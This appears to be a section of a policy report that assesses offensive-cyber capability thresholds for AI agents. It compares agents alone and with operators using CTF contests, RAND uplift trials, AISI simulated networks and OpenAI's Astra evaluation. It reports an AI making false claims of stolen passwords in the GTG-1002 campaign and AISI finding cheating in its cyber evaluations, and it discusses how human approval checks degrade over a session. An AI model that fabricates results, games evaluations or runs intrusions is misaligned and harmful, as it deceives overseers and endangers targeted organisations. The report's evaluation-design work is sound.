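The most direct comparison between an agent alone and the same agent with a person comes from a 24-hour university contest. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compares 95 contestants with 12 combinations of agent software and model on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in computing.

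The agent's developers then returned to the five challenges it had failed, this time watching it and stepping in. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the contest. On one of these challenges, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, which its computer didn't have. The agent did the rest of the work itself after a person experienced in this type of challenge told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the code.

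Some of this help required judgement, particularly the decision to abandon an approach that wasn't working. Supplying the file didn't, because the developers could have installed it beforehand. The developers also knew where the agent had failed, and they didn't report giving it the same extra time without hints. So the hints account for at most the two additional solutions, and some of that gain might have come from trying again.

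Tang and colleagues also studied 41 contestants who could use a chat assistant with the same Claude models as the agents. Most had said they would work through problems step by step with the AI, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. The contestants rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the commands the assistant suggested, and typically reported the result back 23 seconds later. The person who wrote the challenges thought these contestants were serving as an interface between the AI and the computer.

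Those contestants did little more than approve the AI's work, and they did so slowly. But skill still mattered. Contestants with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they gave it, compared with 27 per cent for the others. The strongest contestants also knew more about hacking, and told the assistant what they suspected and what they had already found. An operator who does this at a checkpoint gives the agents information they didn't have.

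A larger contest suggests that expertise and AI reinforce each other. In Hack The Box's comparison, 120 teams with AI agents solved 27 per cent of the challenges, against 16 per cent for 958 teams without them. Elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). However, the teams weren't randomly assigned, so those with agents may already have been better. The comparison also didn't include agents working alone, so it can't show how much of the elite teams' output depended on the people.

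### Novices with chatbots, then agents without them

A campaign's operator may not be an expert. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial of how much AI helps less skilled people. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and divided 157 participants into groups with and without AI. Participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, and the AI group had models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

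Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but most of the trial's estimates of uplift were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the opening questions. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40 per cent of those who did had to ask at least three more times.

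RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two newer models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the only human oversight was occasional help when a process froze. A developer with only the earlier results might reasonably have concluded that the older models offered little help to an amateur attacker.

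The model and the way people used it both changed between the two studies, so it is impossible to tell which made the difference. One AI also benefited from progress that another had left on a target, which may have inflated some results. But the gap is large enough to show that a trial of people using chatbots can badly underestimate what the same people could do with agents a few months later.

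RAND's agents also show that human help can be as minor as restarting a frozen process, which takes no knowledge of hacking and which a simple program could probably do. Read strictly, OpenAI's phrase "without human intervention" could still exclude these runs. A developer applying a full-autonomy threshold would do better to ignore help that any user could give or automate.

None of these designs alone measures both what AI adds to a person and what a person adds to AI. Measuring both takes four groups, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares all four in biology: experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and the models alone. A similar study of hacking would also need agents supervised by novices and agents supervised by experts, because a criminal could be either.

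### What people do when an agent asks for approval

In ordinary work, outside experiments, users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to carry out an action but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic gives the approval figure as 93 per cent in another post.

The difference matters because the operators of GTG-1002 made decisions that were more like approving plans, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to a break-in. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that people at a campaign's checkpoints approve without scrutiny. The 39 per cent figure doesn't prove skill either, since a user may reject a good plan after changing their mind about what they want.

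Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the automated check had missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

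The company published this experiment to justify replacing human approval with the automated check, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. More importantly, the experiment measured protection, and a criminal doesn't want protection from the agents' attack. The decline in the testers' attention is more relevant. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The operator in the invented campaign would reach 50 approvals after ten targets. Each of those reviews takes ten minutes rather than a click, so attention might decline more slowly, but an operator who started out reading carefully could well end up approving requests without careful reading.

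People contribute more when they interrupt an agent or answer its questions. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32 per cent of cases, users were adding technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When the agent stopped by itself, it was offering a choice between approaches 35 per cent of the time and asking for approval or confirmation 11 per cent of the time. If a campaign's agents pause for similar reasons, the operator gives information or a decision, not permission, at most of their checkpoints.

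The need for this help has been falling, at least at Anthropic. Between August and December 2025, its employees went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Newer models may not explain all of this change, because the employees may also have become better at giving instructions.

OpenAI's figures suggest that longer work still often needs a person. In September 2026 the company said that over half of its agents' successful research tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. That help may have been why the tasks succeeded. But the figure counts correcting a research plan the same as restarting a computer, so it doesn't show how much skill the person contributed. Researchers also usually want a particular result, whereas a criminal hacking many companies may not mind which attempts fail.

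### Whether the results still need a human check

GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's work because it made false claims. Anthropic found that Claude had reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Software can catch a bad password by trying it, but recognizing public information requires knowing what is already public. False claims therefore require a human checker mainly where no automatic test exists. Anthropic doesn't report how long the operators' checks took.

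Automatic checks are also imperfect, and the component ARTEMIS used to verify reports still let false ones through. But a criminal needs less accuracy than a company that pays for a security test. If two of 11 claimed break-ins turn out to be false, the attacker loses a little time but still has nine real ones.

It is unclear how much 2026 models still need a person to validate their results. Capture-the-flag exercises don't answer the question, because an agent succeeds only by producing the hidden text, so an invented answer fails. The same is true of the challenges RAND's agents solved. Astra's unaided break-ins on the simulated Zero Energy network show that any mistakes it made there didn't stop it, but they don't show whether it could judge the value of what it might steal. No published study appears to measure how often the newest models fabricate results during real intrusions.

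In Anthropic's September 2026 cases, people still reviewed the results, which is consistent with a continuing need for human involvement. But they might have done so anyway, because the stolen material was the purpose of the attack. Reading it doesn't necessarily mean they were correcting the agents.

A person may also be less able to catch an AI's mistakes as the work gets harder. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) tested 58 people on spotting phishing emails and detecting intrusions. Working with an AI model reduced errors, but people relied more on its feedback when the task was more complex, and how definite it sounded affected their trust in it. These were defensive tasks, but an inexperienced operator carrying out an attack would have a similar difficulty with a confident false report.

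### When the operator's skill limits a campaign

An operator might get better results by letting the agents work alone, even when human help improves their work. Suppose that in the invented campaign the agents break into 30 per cent of targets with the operator's help and 5 per cent alone. With five approvals per target, the operator can handle 48 targets in a 40-hour week, which gives about 14 break-ins.

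Without approvals, the agents would have to attack 288 targets to break into as many as in the supervised version. At 15 hours per target, that would take about 26 agents running day and night, compared with four or five under supervision. The operator's skill makes each attempt six times as likely to succeed, but a criminal with enough computing power could make up for the lack of it by making more attempts.

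This substitution doesn't work if the agents alone almost never succeed. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, they would need 14,400 targets a week and nearly 1,300 agents running continuously. It also doesn't work if failed attempts alert defenders, or if only a few targets are worth attacking, as when a spy wants one ministry's files.

The need for human help therefore mainly limits attacks on particular, well-defended organisations. Operators who don't care whom they attack can do without that help much sooner, when their agents still fail most of the time. If a developer called its model autonomous only once it succeeded reliably, it would classify the agents in this example as dependent on a person, even though they could run the campaign without one.

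## Whether a broader threshold could be tested before release

Testers rarely have long with a new model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) committed early to automated tests partly for this reason, as one of its staff explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Testing an agent alone on a simulated network fits into a short window much more easily than a study that needs human participants. This favours a full-autonomy threshold, unless developers can measure the effect of human help almost as quickly.

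### The UK's 32-step network

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", on which an agent has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

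AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's first network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial systems and which the earlier version had failed to finish. A developer that tested only the earlier version would have underestimated its model's capabilities.

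The simulation is easier than a real attack in several ways. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. The institute's later Zero Energy network, which Astra broke into, has strong security controls, so it is closer to the hardened targets in OpenAI's thresholds.

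Test results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) and expected scores to rise with a higher limit. A full-autonomy test therefore needs an arbitrary limit on computing, much as a test of a supervised campaign needs one on human help. The scores also need checking, because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

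### The evidence behind Astra's Critical rating

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it had evidence from automated benchmarks and from experts who had watched the model work for many hours on real, hardened software.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unknown flaws in the process. On another internal test, made up almost entirely of unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one.

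The expert-led tests address the exploit clause more directly. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, and could run up to 64 subagents. It compromised a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra succeeded against an operating system within 12 hours.

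The browser test included a small human intervention. By asking for a second attempt, the experts told Astra that its first result wasn't good enough, as an operator might at a human checkpoint in a supervised campaign. A very strict reader of "without human intervention" could discount the second success, although any user could have made the same request.

The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" leaves more room for disagreement. OpenAI describes success against two such systems in its expert-led tests. The security company Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges that use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, but that it solved none of the seven hardest and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Both results can be right because the targets and test conditions differed,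 but OpenAI still had to judge how far its two successes would generalise.

Astra also solved a larger share of Irregular's "Hard" challenges (39 per cent) than of its "Medium" ones (30 per cent). The labels were predictions, so a threshold based on expected difficulty may be a poor guide to what a model can do.

### How a human uplift trial works

Testing a partial-automation threshold calls for a human uplift study, in which people attempt difficult tasks with and without AI, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) explains. In the randomised version, chance decides which participants get the model, and both groups have the same tasks and time limit. Researchers estimate the uplift from the difference in how many participants finish, or how quickly.

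The RAND trial gave its 157 novice and technical hackers eight hours each, or as many as 1,250 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would cost about $125,000, which a company that trains frontier models can easily afford. The delay is a bigger problem, because Aguirre and colleagues published the trial on 28 May 2026, about eight months after it began. By then Mythos Preview had finished AISI's network, but the newest models in the trial dated from August 2025.

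Such trials also give unclear answers when hardly anyone completes the task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted laboratory work with either AI or the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the other group finished the whole workflow, roughly four people against five. A task that is too easy causes the opposite problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the test protocol, which left little for a model to improve. The paper concluded that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than try to give a statistical yes or no.

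Their advice would make a trial unsuitable as the trigger for a threshold, but it matters less when the threshold requires a large effect. A trial needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5 to 15 per cent, by the usual standard of significance. RAND had about 78 in each. Detecting a rise from 5 to 50 per cent would require only about 15 in each group. Testing the illustrative skill clause, which concerns whether at least half of novices can complete a professional's break-in, therefore requires a large trial only if the true share is close to half.

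If the baseline is fixed at 2021 tools, researchers could also time the group without AI once and reuse that result for every new model. They would then recruit only the group with AI when a model is ready. They would need a new baseline whenever they changed the tasks, and they would have to keep the tasks secret so that later models didn't learn the answers in training.

### Counting how much help an agent needs

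A less resource-intensive test would give an agent measured amounts of help on a simulated network. A model that stops at step 16 of 32 may need one useful hint to reach the end, or it may need help at every later step. This test could distinguish the two cases, while AISI's average scores do not. Only the first kind of model could support a campaign with a few human checkpoints.

The tester could stop the agent at fixed points and allow only one kind of response. In the simplest version, a program always replies "continue". An agent that succeeds with that help has effectively done the task alone. In the next version, the tester gives a prewritten hint, as Lin and colleagues did in their comparison of agents with professionals. Finally, an expert could read the agent's findings and redirect it while being timed. Reporting the success rate for each amount of help would also show what happens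 with six approvals, instead of stopping at a cut-off of five.

The Last Ones could test the labour clause, which requires at least a tenfold saving of skilled time. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to finish the network, so a model would save at least nine-tenths of the labour if its agents finished as often as experts do, with no more than two hours of an expert's attention per attempt. Ten attempts would take at most 20 expert hours. An operator who spent 50 minutes, as in the invented campaign, would achieve a 24-fold saving. Such a result would be only a proxy, because AISI's estimate doesn't assume 2021 tools and the network is weaker than the clause's "reasonably hardened" organisations.

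Google DeepMind researchers have already devised a way to report how much human help a model receives in tests of whether it could spread and sustain itself. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) describes the method, and *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, in AISI's public test library Inspect Evals, implements it. At each step the agent proposes several actions, 16 by default, ranked from most to least probable. An expert goes down the list and picks the first that makes progress. The test counts picking the action in position *i* as log<sub>2</sub>(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help.

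The first action on the list counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the sixteenth as about 8.1. Five approvals of the agent's first choice would add up to 5 bits, while five rescues with its last choice would add up to about 40. The method separates approval from redirection, and the total indicates how close the agent is to managing alone.

The test would need changes before a developer could use it for a hacking threshold. It counts one bit even for a step that needs no correction, so an agent that took 200 steps without correction would accumulate 200 bits. A person has to watch throughout, which makes the test slow. Bits also measure information rather than labour, and choosing between two options may take a second or require ten years of experience. No published hacking evaluation appears to report its results this way. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a test of long attack operations,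 aims to measure campaigns run "autonomously or near-autonomously", but Irregular reports Astra's result on it as the share of attempts that succeeded.

### Proxies that OpenAI already uses

OpenAI already tests some broad thresholds with proxies. A model reaches High in biology by helping novices, but before releasing Astra, OpenAI compared its scores on four sets of questions about laboratory work with experts' scores. Counting refusals as correct, OpenAI found that Astra exceeded the experts' scores on three of the four sets. The company treated the model as High and noted that further laboratory uplift studies might change that conclusion.

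A developer could test for hacking in the same order, with a quick assisted-agent test before release and then a slower uplift trial to check whether the quick test is a good predictor. The developer would sometimes burden legitimate users with safeguards that later turned out to be unnecessary, but the alternative is to wait for a trial that may finish after the model is obsolete.

OpenAI assessed whether models reached its High cybersecurity threshold with capture-the-flag exercises and a benchmark of known flaws, until its models scored too well for either to be informative. The threshold probably covers models that mainly help people, but both tests measured what the model did alone. A model that performed poorly alone but very well with an operator could therefore have been assessed as below High.

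OpenAI considers saved labour when it designs safeguards. For each of its three catastrophic cyber scenarios, including an attack on critical infrastructure, it assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. It also assesses risk across whole campaigns. OpenAI has not published the estimates, but since it makes these assessments, its staff seem to think the question can be answered.

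### Three rules, applied to the same cases

The table shows how each position treats the invented campaign and two other uses of AI. In the second case, a lone attacker asks a chatbot for advice and does the work by hand. In the third, a security company runs the same agents as in the invented campaign, with the same five approvals, against a client that has agreed to the test. A rule "catches" a case if it requires stronger safeguards on the model involved. Unless the table states otherwise, the model has only the capabilities shown in the case.

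| Case | Full autonomy | Labour or skill clause | Graded levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented campaign, agents need the approvals | Misses it | Catches it if the job took at least 500 minutes of skilled work with 2021 tools | Catches it at L4, or L3 if the operator redirects the work |
| Invented campaign, agents could finish alone | Catches it | Catches it on the same condition | Catches it at L5 |
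| Lone attacker with a chatbot | Misses it | Catches it only if the advice saves nine-tenths of an expert's time or lets half of novices do a professional's job | Misses it, since L1 and L2 bring only usage rules and routine monitoring |
| Authorised security test, agents need the approvals | Leaves it alone | Restricts it, on the same condition as the invented campaign | Restricts it, with identity checks at L4 |

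The graded rule performs worst on the chatbot. An adviser has little autonomy however good its advice is, so a model that turned complete beginners into capable intruders would stay at L1 or L2. Only the skill clause was designed for this case. The chatbots in RAND's trial, where almost nobody completed the harder attacks, would probably not have met it. They would not have met the labour clause either. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

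Every rule that catches the authorised test raises a false alarm, because none of them depends on consent. Such tests are common. AISI's own engineers, for example, used frontier models to look for security mistakes in the institute's research platform. Under a full-autonomy threshold, testers avoid restrictions only until models cross it. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it warned that the safeguards would at first create more friction for defenders than it ultimately intended, and that some legitimate work might stop.

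The rules require different amounts of testing. Testing a full-autonomy rule requires an agent and a target. A graded rule also requires the assisted-agent test, because a tester must know whether the agent requires approval or expertise. The labour clause requires that test plus a human baseline, and the skill clause eventually requires a trial with novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* offers a partial shortcut for that trial, since its participants worked entirely on computers, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

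### How long the gap stayed open

In cybersecurity, full autonomy probably came several months to a year after dangerous supervised campaigns, although the dates come from different companies and measure different things. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in September 2025. Another Anthropic model finished AISI's network without help about seven months later, in April 2026. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, a little over 11 months after Anthropic detected the campaign.

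The starting date may be too early, because GTG-1002 fell far short of severe harm, or too late, because Anthropic could have missed earlier campaigns. April is an early end date for a Critical-style threshold, because The Last Ones has no defenders. September is when a company made its decision, and Astra may have had the ability for weeks before that.

A rough calculation gives a similar wait. In the invented campaign, the agents work for 3 hours between approvals and 15 hours in total, so an unaided model would have to sustain work five times as long. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 11 months. At the eight-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, it takes about 19. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten both trends, which would shorten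 the wait. The calculation assumes that the operator's approvals compensate only for the length of the work, and that an hour of an agent's work always corresponds to the same amount of an expert's time.

OpenAI's High level covered part of the period. For about seven months after its first High-rated release in February 2026, the company had High safeguards but no Critical ones.

The time from the RAND trial's first participants to its publication was about as long as the gap. A developer that waited for a full uplift trial of each model would often learn that supervised campaigns had become dangerous at about the time its automated tests showed that the model no longer needed supervision. An assisted-agent test that takes days could give the developer most of the gap as warning time.

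### After a model can work alone

Astra's Critical rating doesn't affect the conduct conditions in state law, which still exclude a cyberattack that a person meaningfully supervised. If a developer's own tests of assisted agents showed that its model did equally well when a program approved everything, the state would have evidence that an operator's routine approvals had not mattered.

Attackers may also choose weaker models. While Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos Preview, RAND's agents ran on publicly available models, which were good enough for simple, vulnerable targets.

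AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. If that lag holds, people will be able to download a model with Astra's cyber abilities between January and April 2027. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on its simulated networks, and about as well as Opus 4.6 from February on shorter hacking tasks. Opus 4.5 came out two months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002, so a supervised campaign of that kind may now be possible with GLM-5.2, without an account that a provider could close. However, AISI measured unaided performance, and a model that scores as well alone may respond less well to an operator's direction.

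Some large-scale harms don't require a break-in. AISI has developed a way to measure how text-based models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. A fraud operation that deceives thousands of people doesn't require unknown software flaws or novel attack strategies, so it wouldn't lead OpenAI to rate a model Critical, whether or not a person approves each message. The labour clause would also miss it, because it counts break-ins. To cover fraud, a developer would need a separate threshold with its own tasks, human baseline and damage estimate.
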